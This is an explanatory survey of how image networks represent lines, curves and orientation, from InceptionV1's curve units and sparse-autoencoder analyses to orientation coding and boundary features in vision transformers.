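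## Line and curve units in the InceptionV1 image classifier

Le and Kayal's test suggested that a convolutional classifier can detect edges in general only by combining first-layer filters in later layers. A group of researchers, mostly at OpenAI, traced unit by unit how this happens in InceptionV1, a classifier introduced by Google researchers in 2014 and trained on the ImageNet photographs. The group published its findings as a series called Circuits in the online journal Distill in 2020 and 2021. In the opening article, *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued that one can study single units and the weights between them much as biologists study cells.

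The Circuits articles treat each channel as one unit and name it by its layer and number. Unit 3b:379, for example, is channel 379 of the layer mixed3b.

### An inventory of 1,056 units

In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) sorted all the units in the first five layers into families. They judged each unit by the images that activated it and its connections to the layers before and after. The researchers studied some units for months and others for a few minutes. They suspect some of the families are real but describe many as categories of convenience.

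| Layer | Units | Families related to lines and edges |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Gabor-like filters |
| conv2d1 | 64 | "Complex Gabor" units |
| conv2d2 | 192 | Line units (about a quarter of the layer), tiny curves, corners |
| mixed3a | 256 | Curves, triangles, small circles, 15 high-low frequency units |
| mixed3b | 480 | 10 curve units, circles, spirals, object boundaries |

Olah and colleagues report that most units in the first layer are either Gabor filters or detectors of colour contrast. These units are messier than first-layer units in other networks, perhaps because training methods in 2014 sent only weak error signals back to the earliest layers.

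The Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs with opposite signs, so one member responds where the other gives zero. A complex Gabor unit in the next layer receives positive weights from both members and from other filters of similar orientation. It therefore responds to an edge whichever side is dark and is less sensitive to the edge's exact position, like Hubel and Wiesel's complex cells. Line units appear one layer later and respond more to a single long line than to a striped pattern.

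The high-low frequency units show that a unit can have a preferred orientation without detecting lines. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen of these units, each of which responds to fine detail on one side of its receptive field and coarse patterns on the other. This contrast often occurs where an object in focus stands in front of a blurred background. The units receive one group of inputs for fine texture and another for coarse texture, and neither group depends much on orientation. The orientation comes from the layout of the weights, which are positive for fine texture on one side and negative on the other, with the reverse for coarse texture.

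The connections from these units to later ones fit this account. Of the 20 units in mixed3b that they connect to most strongly, eight help to detect boundaries, and these mostly respond the same way whichever side has the fine detail. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* also describes similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a residual network, always about 30 per cent of the way through the layers.

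### Ten curve units and the images that activate them

The best-studied family consists of ten units in mixed3b. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, most strongly at one orientation. A curve's orientation, unlike a line's, ranges over a full 360 degrees, because a cup-shaped curve becomes an arch when turned by 180 degrees.

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) split the statement that these units detect curves into four claims: curves themselves, rather than something that accompanies them, cause the response; the units respond to many kinds of curve; they have no important second function; and together they cover all orientations.

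To test the first claim, they used feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase a unit's response. The result was always a curve, even when they added a term that rewarded images for differing from one another. Everything in such an image is there because it raised the response, so the curve causes the response and doesn't merely coincide with it. But an image made to produce the largest possible response may be a poor guide to how a unit responds to ordinary photographs.

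They therefore collected photographs that produced every level of response in unit 3b:379, including negative sums that the ReLU would turn into zero:

| Sum before the ReLU | Typical images |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves in the preferred orientation |
| Weakly positive | Curves that are too flat, slightly turned or interrupted by an angle |
| Near zero | Straight lines, images without arcs, some curves about 45 degrees off |
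| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

Cammarata also sorted over 800 of these images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing the unit's responses. The four labels corresponded closely to different levels of response.

Many of the photographs that activated the unit most strongly showed clocks, so the unit might detect clocks. Before the ReLU, the unit's sum is a linear function of the activity in mixed3a, so each earlier unit contributes its activity multiplied by the weight connecting it to this unit. Cammarata and colleagues turned these contributions back into pictures, which traced the curved outlines in the photographs.

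The unit's weak responses are harder to interpret. The unit is active in only 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly, and many of the weak responses came from images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves. Weighted by size and frequency, responses to curves and imperfect curves make up 55 per cent of the unit's total output. Cammarata and colleagues attribute much of the rest to labelling errors, because their pictures of what earlier units contributed often revealed faint curves that he had missed. This evidence is not fully independent, because the method draws whatever excites the earlier units, and some of those units detect small curves themselves.

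### Drawn curves, angles and lines

Cammarata and colleagues drew curves to test the units because photographs are not labelled with the orientation and radius of every curve. Some simple drawings produced responses 24 standard deviations above the unit's average. Colour, brightness and whether the shape was filled in made little difference. The units responded to curves with a wide range of radii. They also responded partially to straight edges, which can be regarded as curves with an infinite radius, when the edges were within a narrow band of orientations.

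A curve unit also responded to two lines meeting at an angle when one of them was tangent to the unit's preferred curve. The response grew as Cammarata and colleagues gradually rounded the corner. This increase would be expected if the unit detects curves and responds weakly to their parts, but not if it responds equally to any shape in the right orientation.

In the drawings, changes in orientation or radius that a person could hardly see sometimes altered a unit's response by several standard deviations. The unit's smooth tuning curve therefore comes partly from averaging.

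When the researchers rotated photographs instead, each unit had a bell-shaped tuning curve, and as one unit's response fell, the next unit's rose. The ten units still left two large gaps and some smaller ones in the full circle of orientations. Other units in the same layer, which respond to curves in two quite different orientations, partly fill these gaps.

### How earlier units combine into a curve unit

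A unit's incoming weights show how it produces the responses observed with images. Curve units in mixed3b receive their main input from smaller, simpler curve units and from line units, both in mixed3a. The weights between each pair of channels form a 5 by 5 grid, with one weight for each relative position. Olah and colleagues examined the weights from the simpler curve units in detail. When a simpler curve unit and the mixed3b curve unit it feeds have similar orientations, the positive weights form an arc, surrounded by zero or slightly negative weights. When their orientations are opposite, the weights along the arc are negative.

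The same principle works for line units. As a simplified example, suppose a unit for cup-shaped curves takes input from three places. On the left, it has a weight of +1 for a line that slopes down from left to right and −1 for a line that slopes up. In the middle, it has a weight of +1 for a horizontal line. On the right, it has a weight of +1 for a line that slopes up and −1 for a line that slopes down. Its bias is −1.

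| Image | Left | Middle | Right | Total with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Straight horizontal line | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Arch | −1 | +1 | −1 | −2 |

The order matches the photographs for unit 3b:379, where well-oriented curves are at the top, straight lines are near zero and opposing curves are far below. Without the negative weights, the arch would score the same as the straight line.

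Curve units in conv2d2 and mixed3a also respond weakly to a curve turned by 180 degrees, which Cammarata and colleagues call an echo. The curve units in mixed3b have no echoes, possibly because only they have strong negative weights from opposing curves.

The arrangement of the weights rotates with the curve unit's preferred orientation. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues describe such rotated copies, joined by symmetric weights, as a common pattern in trained networks. The network had to learn each copy separately, because convolutional networks share weights across positions but not orientations.

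In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account of the weights by using it to build curve units without any training. They set the weights of an artificial network by hand, with hundreds of units in five layers leading up to the curve units. The hand-made units responded to drawn curves approximately as the trained ones did, across a range of radii and orientations. This is strong evidence that the proposed mechanism is sufficient. It is weaker evidence about anything else the trained units might do, because the trained weights also include many small ones whose function nobody has explained.

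The projective field of the curve units, meaning the later units they feed, provides another check on what they detect. It includes units for circles, spirals and curved three-dimensional surfaces, all of which a curve helps to identify. By layer mixed4a, it becomes hard to say whether a unit detects a shape or an object. For example, photographs suggest that unit 4a:406 responds to the rims of cups and pans seen at a slant, although it at first looks like a detector of upward-facing curves with puzzling responses at two other angles.

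Olah and colleagues found curve units in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network too, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

Many units are harder to describe than the curve units. Unit 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Feature visualisation shows whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny bonnets rather than a property they share. Researchers call such units polysemantic. They also make weights hard to interpret, because if two connected units have five meanings each, the weight between them represents 25 possible connections.

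Olah and colleagues found a clue to the cause by following one feature from layer to layer. A unit in layer mixed4c detects cars, with positive weights for windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. It feeds several units in the next layer that mainly detect dogs, and that layer has no car unit of its own. The network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them again, so it cannot have mixed them because it failed to tell them apart.

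A layer can store more features than it has units if each feature turns on a combination of units. "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" called this superposition, and Elhage and colleagues later studied it in small models. For example, in a layer of four units, suppose every feature turns on a different pair. Four units form six pairs, so the layer can store six features, and each unit takes part in three of them.

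A unit in the next layer can recover a feature by adding the outputs of that feature's two units and a bias of −1. If the feature is present, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. For a feature that shares one unit with the active pair, the sum is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and for one that shares neither, it is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The code works as long as only one feature is present. If two features with no unit in common occur together, all four units turn on, and the next layer registers all six features as present.

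Cars and dogs seldom cause this problem because they rarely appear in the same place. Large layers have much more room for superposition. A layer of n units has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

If a feature is a pattern over several units, examining units one at a time will not reveal it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find such patterns. It approximates the activity x of a layer at one image position as

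x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ,

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a learned direction, meaning a fixed pattern over the layer's units, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that direction in the present activity. The strengths are never negative, and most of them are zero. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus λ times the sum of the strengths.

A sparse autoencoder uses almost the same loss function that Olshausen and Field applied to patches of photographs. The main difference is that a typical sparse autoencoder calculates each unit's activation in one step, from a weighted sum and a ReLU, without competition between units.

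In the four-unit layer, the feature that turns on the first two units produces the activity (1, 1, 0, 0). An autoencoder with one direction per unit would need two strengths of 1, totalling 2. A single direction of length 1 that points halfway between the two units needs a strength of only √2, about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the feature's direction over the units' directions.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers. Each learned from 5 billion samples of activity, drawn from ten positions in every ImageNet photograph. Most positions show background and produce little activity, so Gorton sampled strongly active positions more often. In mixed3b, the autoencoder covered only one of the layer's four parallel branches. That branch has 96 channels, and the autoencoder had eight times as many directions. According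 to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, all 30 of the layer's curve-related units are in that branch.

Some of the autoencoder's curve features closely matched known units. Others responded to orientations between the units' peaks, so the layer's activity evidently contained information about these orientations even though no single unit specialised in them. Gorton measured both kinds of feature with the same drawn curves that Cammarata and colleagues had used, so the comparison is fair.

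The autoencoders also split some units with mixed responses. Unit 3b:376 responds to boundaries, particularly those with fur on one side, and the learned features included a general boundary detector and a detector for fur boundaries in the same orientation. Unit 3b:359, which responds to curves in two orientations, split mainly into three features, one for each curve and one for both. Gorton suspected that the feature for both curves was a fault of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. As λ grew, the maximum response of that feature fell and those of the two single-curve features rose.

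That trend supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also means the list of features depends on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton describes the work as a very early report and gives examples instead of a systematic count. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies the method to later layers of the same network.

### One block of directions for every curve

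A sparse autoencoder represents each feature as a single direction whose strength can vary. Curve orientation doesn't fit this form well, because it varies continuously and returns to its starting point after a full turn. As a curve rotates, the layer's activity moves along a closed loop. Fel and colleagues argue that this loop is the feature, and that single units and autoencoder features each capture part of it.

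Their method, a block-sparse featuriser, learns groups of directions called blocks. In the version they applied to the curves, the directions within a block are at right angles to one another. The method measures how strongly the activity points into each block,

zᵍ = γ·xDᵍᵀ,

where Dᵍ holds the directions of block g and γ is a single learned number. It keeps the few blocks for which zᵍ is longest, sets the others to zero and rebuilds the activity from what remains. The length of zᵍ then indicates how strongly a curve is present, and its direction within the block indicates which curve. Unlike an autoencoder's strengths, the numbers in zᵍ can be negative, so a block can represent a whole circle and not only one corner of it.

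Fel and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data made by adding up circles, spheres and other known shapes. A single block recovered between 93 and 97 per cent of the variance of each shape on average, compared with about 53 per cent for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. When they applied the method to InceptionV1, one block of 16 directions responded to drawn curves at every orientation.

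To find out how the block represents orientation, they turned a drawn curve through 360 degrees and recorded the block's contribution m(θ) to the rebuilt activity at each angle θ. Because m(θ) repeats after a full turn, one can write it as a sum of waves, called Fourier components:

m(θ) = m₀ + Σ [aₖ cos(kθ) + bₖ sin(kθ)], for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Here m₀ is the average, and each aₖ and bₖ is a fixed pattern within the block. Component k completes k cycles as the curve makes one full turn. The first component has opposite values for a cup and an arch. The second has the same value for both, as a line detector would, and the third repeats every 120 degrees. Component k's share of the variance is |aₖ|² + |bₖ|² divided by the sum of that quantity over all components.

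The first three components had shares of 59, 18 and 12 per cent. A flat circle would have only the first, so the loop bends through several further dimensions. Fel and colleagues use the second component to explain why the tuning of some families of curve units repeats every 180 degrees instead of 360.

### The null baseline

Any repeating signal, even noise, has some Fourier components beyond the first, so Fel and colleagues checked in an appendix whether noise or the block itself could have produced the second and third. They kept only the first component of the response that the block receives from the network. In one test they passed this component to the block alone, and in the other they added random noise with the same variance as the part they had removed. The table gives the percentage of variance in each component.

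| Signal | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's response, before the block | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| Block's contribution | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Baseline: first component only | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Baseline: first component and noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The noise is spread over hundreds of components, so each contains very little of it. The measured second component is 470 times as large as in the noise baseline, and the third is 314 times as large. The block cannot have created these components either, because it adds none when its input contains only the first. They must come from the network, whose own response contains even more of them.

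However, neither baseline represents the rival explanation, in which the network has separate units that each detect curves of one orientation. If these units all have the same tuning curve, each centred on its own preferred orientation, their Fourier components differ in phase but not in size. The shares for the whole set are therefore the same as those for one unit, however many units there are and wherever their centres lie.

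For a bell-shaped tuning curve with a standard deviation of σ radians, the share of component k is proportional to e^(−k²σ²). If σ is 20 degrees, or 0.35 radians, the first four shares are 43, 30, 16 and 7 per cent. The shares measured in the network are 44, 26, 17 and 7 per cent. Ten ordinary curve units with tuning curves this wide would thus produce nearly the same components as Fel and colleagues found, so the components are no evidence against separate detectors.

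### Separate detectors or a population code

The ring is not evidence against separate detectors either. Whenever units with overlapping tuning curves cover all orientations, their joint activity traces a closed loop as the curve in the image rotates, so a ring and a family of tuned units can describe the same activity.

Fel and colleagues have a good argument that sparse autoencoders exaggerate the number of curve features. Suppose the activity lies on a flat circle of radius 1, and the autoencoder's directions are spaced evenly around it. An orientation that falls on one of the directions costs a total strength of 1. One that falls halfway between two of them needs both:

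| Directions around the circle | Total strength halfway between two |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 1.02 |

Extra directions always reduce the penalty, so an autoencoder with spare capacity will divide the circle more finely even if the network makes no such division. The features that filled Gorton's gaps could have arisen this way. They show that the layer's activity distinguishes those orientations, but not that the network has a separate feature for each.

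A similar objection applies to the block, because its selection rule depends only on the length of zᵍ. A block can therefore use all 16 of its directions without being counted as less sparse, which favors grouping related detectors in one block. Fel and colleagues showed that blocks describe a network's activity in fewer bits than single directions, which would be a reason to prefer blocks, but they made that comparison on a vision transformer, not on InceptionV1's curves.

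The block also cannot show whether the ring is aligned with the network's own units, which is the property that most favours separate detectors. Rotating the directions within a block leaves every length unchanged, so the method fits equally well. Yet the ten curve units each have one clear peak, whereas a random rotation would generally give units with several peaks or none. Something in training aligned them with narrow ranges of orientation, most likely the ReLU, which acts on each unit separately.

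| Observation | Separate detectors | One continuous code |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the ten units has a single peak | Expected | Needs the ReLU or another cause |
| Weights form arcs that rotate with the preferred orientation | Expected | Compatible |
| Neighbouring units respond to the same curve | Only if tuning is broad | Expected |
| Autoencoder features fill the gaps between units | Needs superposition | Expected |
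| One block covers every orientation | Compatible | Expected |
| Several Fourier components | Expected | Compatible |

The curve units behave like a coarse code in which each unit is also a detector. Suppose ten units were spaced evenly, 36 degrees apart, with the 20-degree tuning curves of the earlier calculation. A curve halfway between two units would activate both at 67 per cent of their maximum. If the curve turned 9 degrees towards one of them, that unit would rise to 90 per cent and the other would fall to 40. Either unit alone indicates roughly which way a curve faces, so the code is local for a range of orientations. It is distributed for an exact orientation, which the two units together determine much more precisely.

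Some researchers describe groups of units from the start, which avoids choosing between units and rings. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) borrows from neuroscience the idea of a tuning dimension, a stimulus property that accounts for much of the variation in a group's activity. Its method finds these properties automatically, and correctly identified them in the first two layers of InceptionV1.

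Two experiments could further distinguish these interpretations. One could train a block-sparse featuriser on an artificial layer that contains only ten independent curve detectors. If a single block represented all ten, the same result in InceptionV1 would be weak evidence of how the network itself divides orientation. One could also rotate the activity of the real curve units among themselves just before the ReLU, then retrain the later layers, as Brown and colleagues did for whole layers of another network. If accuracy recovered fully, the network would need the ring but not these particular units.

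## Orientation in vision transformers

Vision transformers drop most of the restrictions built into convolutional networks such as InceptionV1. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard design, which has since become dominant in computer vision.

### Patches and attention

A vision transformer first cuts the image into non-overlapping square patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The network multiplies these by a table of weights, the same for every patch, to produce a list of numbers called a token. It then adds a learned list of numbers that depends on the patch's position, because the later steps would otherwise treat the patches as an unordered set.

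The tokens pass through a series of blocks, 12 in the smallest model that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe. Each block has two steps. In the first, called attention, every token collects information from all the others. The network computes a query q, a key k and a value v from each token, all of them short lists of numbers. The share of its information that token i takes from token j is

Aᵢⱼ = e^(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ e^(qᵢ·kₘ/√d),

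where d is the length of the query, and the result for token i is Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ. Several "heads" do this in parallel with different weights. In the second step, each token passes separately through a small network with one hidden layer, which has 3,072 units in the smallest model. Each step adds its result to the token instead of replacing it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream.

The attention formula does not include the distance between two patches, so a patch in one corner can take information from the opposite corner in the first block. The position embeddings also start with no information about the image's layout, so the network has to learn which patches are neighbours. A small receptive field after the patch step is therefore evidence of learning, as it is in a fully connected network.

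Trained transformers develop some local connections. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the average distance over which each attention head collects information and found that, in the lowest layers, some heads reached across most of the image while others stayed close to their own patch. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues found the same mixture in networks trained on about 300 million images. When large models were trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, their lowest layers did not develop the short-range heads, and the models performed much worse.

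Raghu and colleagues also measured how strongly each pixel affects a token. Receptive fields in the lower layers were larger than those in a convolutional network, and by the middle of the transformer they covered much of the image. A token's own patch kept a strong influence throughout because the residual stream carries the patch's information forward directly.

### The filters in the patch step

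The patch step is a convolution that applies its filters every 16 pixels, whereas AlexNet applies its first filters every four. Each number in a token comes from its own filter, which covers 16 by 16 pixels in three colours. A filter with a narrow vertical-line pattern in its middle columns won't detect a vertical line five pixels to the side, and neither will any neighbouring copy of that filter. The network therefore needs several filters to detect a vertical line anywhere within a patch.

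Individual filters may not be the right things to examine, because no nonlinear function acts separately on each filter's output and later layers could use mixtures of the filters equally well. Dosovitskiy and colleagues instead displayed the filters' principal components, which looked like plausible building blocks for the fine structure in a patch. The survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) compares 28 of these components with AlexNet's filters and describes oriented structure in both, spread over a wider area in the transformer.

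That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. If small oriented filters were equally common at every position in the patch, the correlation between two weights would depend only on the distance between their pixels. The principal components would then be waves across the whole patch, as they are for photographs, even though each filter covered only a small part of it.

The filters also contain fewer distinct patterns than their number suggests. *ResVision* (2026) reports an effective rank of about 242 for the patch filters of an image encoder whose output is fed to a language model. The effective rank would be 768 if the filters used 768 independent patterns equally strongly, and 1 if they were all copies of a single pattern.

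In *Quick ViTs*, Nordström and colleagues (2025) built transformers whose patch filters came in sets related by quarter turns and mirror images. Replacing these with unrestricted filters lowered ImageNet accuracy from 83.0 to 82.4 per cent, so having matching filters at several orientations helped slightly, at least in a network whose next layers were built to use them.

### Gratings and three choices of unit

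Mohan and colleagues looked for orientation in the blocks after the patch step. In their IRIS study, Mohan and colleagues showed trained networks striped patches at 36 orientations, four phases and five stripe widths, which makes 720 images. They recorded activity at nine depths, from the first block to the last, and tried three definitions of a unit:

- **Raw coordinates** are the individual numbers in the residual stream. Mohan and colleagues treat these as a baseline, because the residual stream has no privileged basis.
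- **MLP neurons** are the hidden units of the small network in each block. They have a privileged basis and are the closest equivalent to the hidden units in older networks.
- **Autoencoder features** are directions that a sparse autoencoder learns from a block's activity. Mohan and colleagues relied mainly on these.

For each image, they averaged a unit's response over all the patches. They then combined the responses r₁ to r₄ to the four phases:

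r = √[(r₁² + r₂² + r₃² + r₄²)/4].

A unit with responses of 1, 0, −1 and 0 gets a value of 0.71, as does a unit that always responds with 0.71. Much like the response of a complex cell, this value does not depend on where the light and dark stripes fall. Finally, for each unit, they kept the stripe width that gave the highest orientation selectivity index.

Choosing the best of five widths raises the index even for a unit with no real preference. Mohan and colleagues allowed for this with a shuffle test. They randomly reassigned the orientation labels on all five tuning curves many times, each time keeping the highest of the five resulting indices. They counted a unit as selective if fewer than 5 per cent of these shuffled results matched or exceeded its real index.

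Mohan and colleagues used a separate measure to describe the whole population of units. For each pair of images, they measured the angle between the two patterns of activity, then correlated these angles with the differences in orientation. The score is high if gratings with similar orientations produce similar activity and perpendicular gratings produce very different activity. Rotating the axes does not change the angles between patterns, so the score does not depend on which directions are treated as units.

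### Depth, training task and size

In most of the networks, the population score rose in the early layers, peaked and then fell. The number of selective autoencoder features was also highest in the early layers. Selective features typically had tuning curves with a half-width of 15 to 40 degrees at half the peak height. Mohan and colleagues describe this range as similar to the range for cells in the primary visual cortex.

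The networks differed most in how long the orientation code lasted:

| Network | Training task | Population score |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, DINOv3 | Give matching outputs for different views of an image | Stays high to about 60 per cent of the depth |
| OpenCLIP | Match images with captions | Rises, then falls |
| DeiT III | Name the category of object | Rises, then falls |
| AIMv2 | Predict image patches and caption words in sequence | Collapses by about 10 per cent of the depth |
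| MAE | Fill in hidden patches | Still rising at the last layer |

MAE (masked autoencoder) also kept the most selective features in its deep layers. Its task resembles the one that led denoising autoencoders to learn stroke detectors, since a network can use the direction of an edge to continue it into a missing patch. But the task can't fully explain the result, because AIMv2 also learns to predict image patches and loses the orientation code sooner than any other network in the table.

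Model size mattered much less. Mohan and colleagues compared models ranging from 22 million to over a billion weights. Within most families, plots of the score against relative depth were nearly the same for every size. For example, a peak at block 3 of a 12-block network would appear around block 6 of a 24-block one. AIMv2 was again the exception, and its curve changed considerably with size. Its larger versions have wider blocks, but all versions have 24 of them. Mohan and colleagues suggest that width changes what a layer encodes while depth does not, though AIMv2 is the only family they tested that grew in width alone.

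Mohan and colleagues conclude that the training task has a stronger effect than the data or the network's design. The evidence is suggestive, but they studied existing networks that differed in more than the training task. As a control, they compared OpenCLIP with MetaCLIP, which uses the same training task but a different collection of images. They had no similar control to separate the effect of the task from that of the images for DINOv2, MAE or AIMv2. Training the same transformer on the same images with each task would be a better test.

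Mohan and colleagues also adapted six networks to nine visual tasks, leaving the blocks before a chosen depth unchanged and training the rest. In all six networks, the best depth to start training was at or very near the peak of the population score, so the score could help in choosing that depth. However, a stronger orientation code in the deep layers was no advantage by itself. When the team left the networks unchanged and trained only a simple output layer, MAE did much worse overall than DINOv2 and DINOv3.

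### How much the selectivity test can show

The shuffle test shows that a unit's response varies systematically with orientation, but the variation can be tiny. Mohan and colleagues subtract the minimum response before computing the index, so a response that changes smoothly between 10 and 10.2 as the grating turns scores 0.5, as in the earlier example. Shuffled versions of this curve usually score about 0.1, and the highest of five exceeds 0.26 only about one time in 20. The unit therefore counts as selective even though its response changes by only 2 per cent.

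Untrained networks also contain many "selective" units, partly because random weights give units slight orientation preferences, as in convolutional networks with random filters, and artificial networks have no response noise to hide these preferences. The share of selective units in a trained network is therefore meaningful only when compared with the share in an untrained network of the same design.

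Mohan and colleagues compared orientation selectivity in the MLP neurons of one network, a large OpenCLIP model, with and without training. Training increased the number of selective neurons in the early and middle layers and reduced it in the deep layers. The early layers reached their final state soon after training began, while the deep layers continued to lose selectivity. Training therefore affects orientation tuning, but a raw count of selective neurons would exaggerate how much of the tuning the network learned, because some neurons are selective without training.

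*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite order of development, with deep layers stabilising earlier and more strongly than shallow ones. The study used sparse autoencoders to follow features through training. It examined only the class token, an extra token that gathers information for the final classification, whereas Mohan and colleagues averaged over the image patches and left the class token out. The two results can both be right if patch features stabilise in shallow layers first and class token features do not.

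The gratings also limit the conclusions because they are artificial and coarse. By Mohan and colleagues' formula, the finest gratings for a network with 16-pixel patches have 6 cycles per image. In a 224-pixel image, each cycle is then 37 pixels wide. A single patch contains less than half a cycle, so it looks more like a gradual change in brightness than a line. Henderson and Serences found that fine gratings revealed a bias in the first layers of a convolutional network that did not appear with broader stripes, so finer gratings might change the results here too.

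The autoencoders were also small. Each learned 2,048 features from 256 photographs, or about 50,000 tokens for a network with 196 patches per image. Gorton's autoencoders for InceptionV1 learned from 5 billion samples. More data or a larger set of features might change the number of oriented features.

### Orientation after its geometry has changed

A layer with a low population score can still retain information about orientation. In an appendix, Mohan and colleagues report training a linear model to predict a grating's orientation from a layer's average activity. Its targets were sin 2θ and cos 2θ, with the angle doubled as in the selectivity index. On held-out gratings, the model accounted for more than 95 per cent of the variance in the targets, in every network and at every depth they tested.

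Both results can hold at once. Suppose a layer has three numbers: cos 2θ, sin 2θ, and a third that is 10 for fine stripes and −10 for coarse ones. Two perpendicular gratings with fine stripes differ by 0.02 on the angle-based measure, where the maximum is 2, while a fine and a coarse grating with the same orientation differ by 1.98. The population score would be close to zero, even though the first two numbers determine the orientation exactly.

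So orientation seems to remain in the activity of deep layers but no longer dominate it. The decoding result is weaker evidence that training preserves orientation, because Mohan and colleagues report no comparable figure for an untrained network. The decoding result also doesn't show whether the later layers use the information.

The network may lose other details of the stripes. *ResVision* describes a test that used pairs of gratings with the light and dark stripes swapped. When each cycle was 16 pixels wide, the distance between the network's responses to the two gratings was 1.42 after the patch step but only 0.07 in the final tokens. A linear model could also reconstruct very fine stripes from the output of the patch step, but only patterns with cycles wider than about 42 pixels from the final tokens. A deep layer could therefore still indicate which way the stripes run after losing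 most of the information about where each one lies.

### Boundaries in photographs

The IRIS results average each unit's responses over all 196 patches, so they do not show where in the image a unit responds. A unit that responds strongly to a vertical edge at one patch can have the same average as a unit that responds weakly to vertical edges at every patch. As a result, neither the selectivity test nor the population score can identify a unit that detects a vertical line at a particular place.

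Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, kept the patches separate and used photographs. For each patch, a linear model predicted from that patch's token alone whether the patch contained part of a boundary that people had marked. The table gives average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of the patches and about 0.34 for a random ranking, since about 34 per cent of the test patches contained a boundary.

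| Layer | Trained network | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Patch step | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 12 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

The patch step alone gives a linear model little information about boundaries. Most of the improvement comes in the first three blocks, where patches can exchange information. A network with random weights shows some of this improvement, but the trained network does much better until the last layer. The rise and fall resemble the IRIS results, so the pattern is not limited to gratings. However, the labels did not include the direction of a boundary, so the linear model could have relied on information other than orientation.

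The evidence that transformers share the human advantage for horizontal lines is weaker. Bahador (2025), in *Vision Transformers Exhibit Human-Like Biases*, adapted a trained transformer to report the angle of a drawn line and found the smallest errors at 180 degrees, which is horizontal. But the output scale ran from −1 at 0 degrees to nearly 1 at 360, so 180 degrees was in the middle. A network whose uncertain predictions fell near the middle would be most accurate there for reasons unrelated to vision. Moving the zero point of the scale could test this.

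### Curve features and position features

The best evidence about single features comes from *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025). The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of three transformers: a classifier, DINOv2 and CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. They examined 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in all, and described each from the images and patches that activated it most. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 non-experts found the features easier to interpret than individual neurons.

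Many features in the first layers responded to patterns within a single patch, such as lines and changes of colour. One detected an L-shaped corner when it fitted inside a patch, but not when a patch boundary cut through it. The patch grid therefore affects what the early layers detect, even though attention could in principle combine information across patches.

The researchers found curve-detecting features in the classifier's second layer. They tested these features with drawn curves of different angles and curvatures, one in each patch, and recorded the highest response at each angle. Each feature responded to a particular range of angles, and together they covered the full circle, much like InceptionV1's curve units. Unlike those units, these features are directions in the residual stream, so they need not correspond to single hidden units.

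The researchers also estimated which earlier features contribute to a curve feature by calculating how a small change in one would affect the other. They did this for a feature in the fourth layer that detects arches. Colour-contrast features in the first layer contributed to a line feature in the second, which contributed to a simpler curve feature. That curve feature helped to activate the arch feature. The sequence resembles the one in InceptionV1, but the evidence is less detailed. The weights in InceptionV1 showed whether the line features had to lie along an arc, but this method cannot, because it averages activity over the patches.

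Other features indicate position. To find them, the researchers measured how much a feature's activity depends on which patch it comes from. If a feature is active in a fraction fₚ of images at patch p, and in a fraction f overall, its score is

(1/T) Σₚ [fₚ log(fₚ/f) + (1 − fₚ) log((1 − fₚ)/(1 − f))],

where T is the number of patches. This is the mutual information between activity and position. It is zero for a feature that is equally common everywhere, and the researchers counted a feature as a position detector if its score was above 0.05. A feature that is always active in one row of a 14 by 14 grid and never elsewhere scores 0.26, using natural logarithms. In the early layers, the position detectors they found tended to mark particular rows, columns or patches. Those in deeper layers covered broader areas, and together the detectors covered the whole image.

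The test would miss some features that depend on position. A feature that is always active at exactly one patch scores only 0.03, because it is inactive almost everywhere. More importantly for line detectors, a feature that responds only to vertical lines in the leftmost column of patches would score only 0.02 if each of those patches contained such a line in 10 per cent of images. The test finds features that indicate position largely regardless of image content, but it cannot rule out features that combine a position with an orientation.

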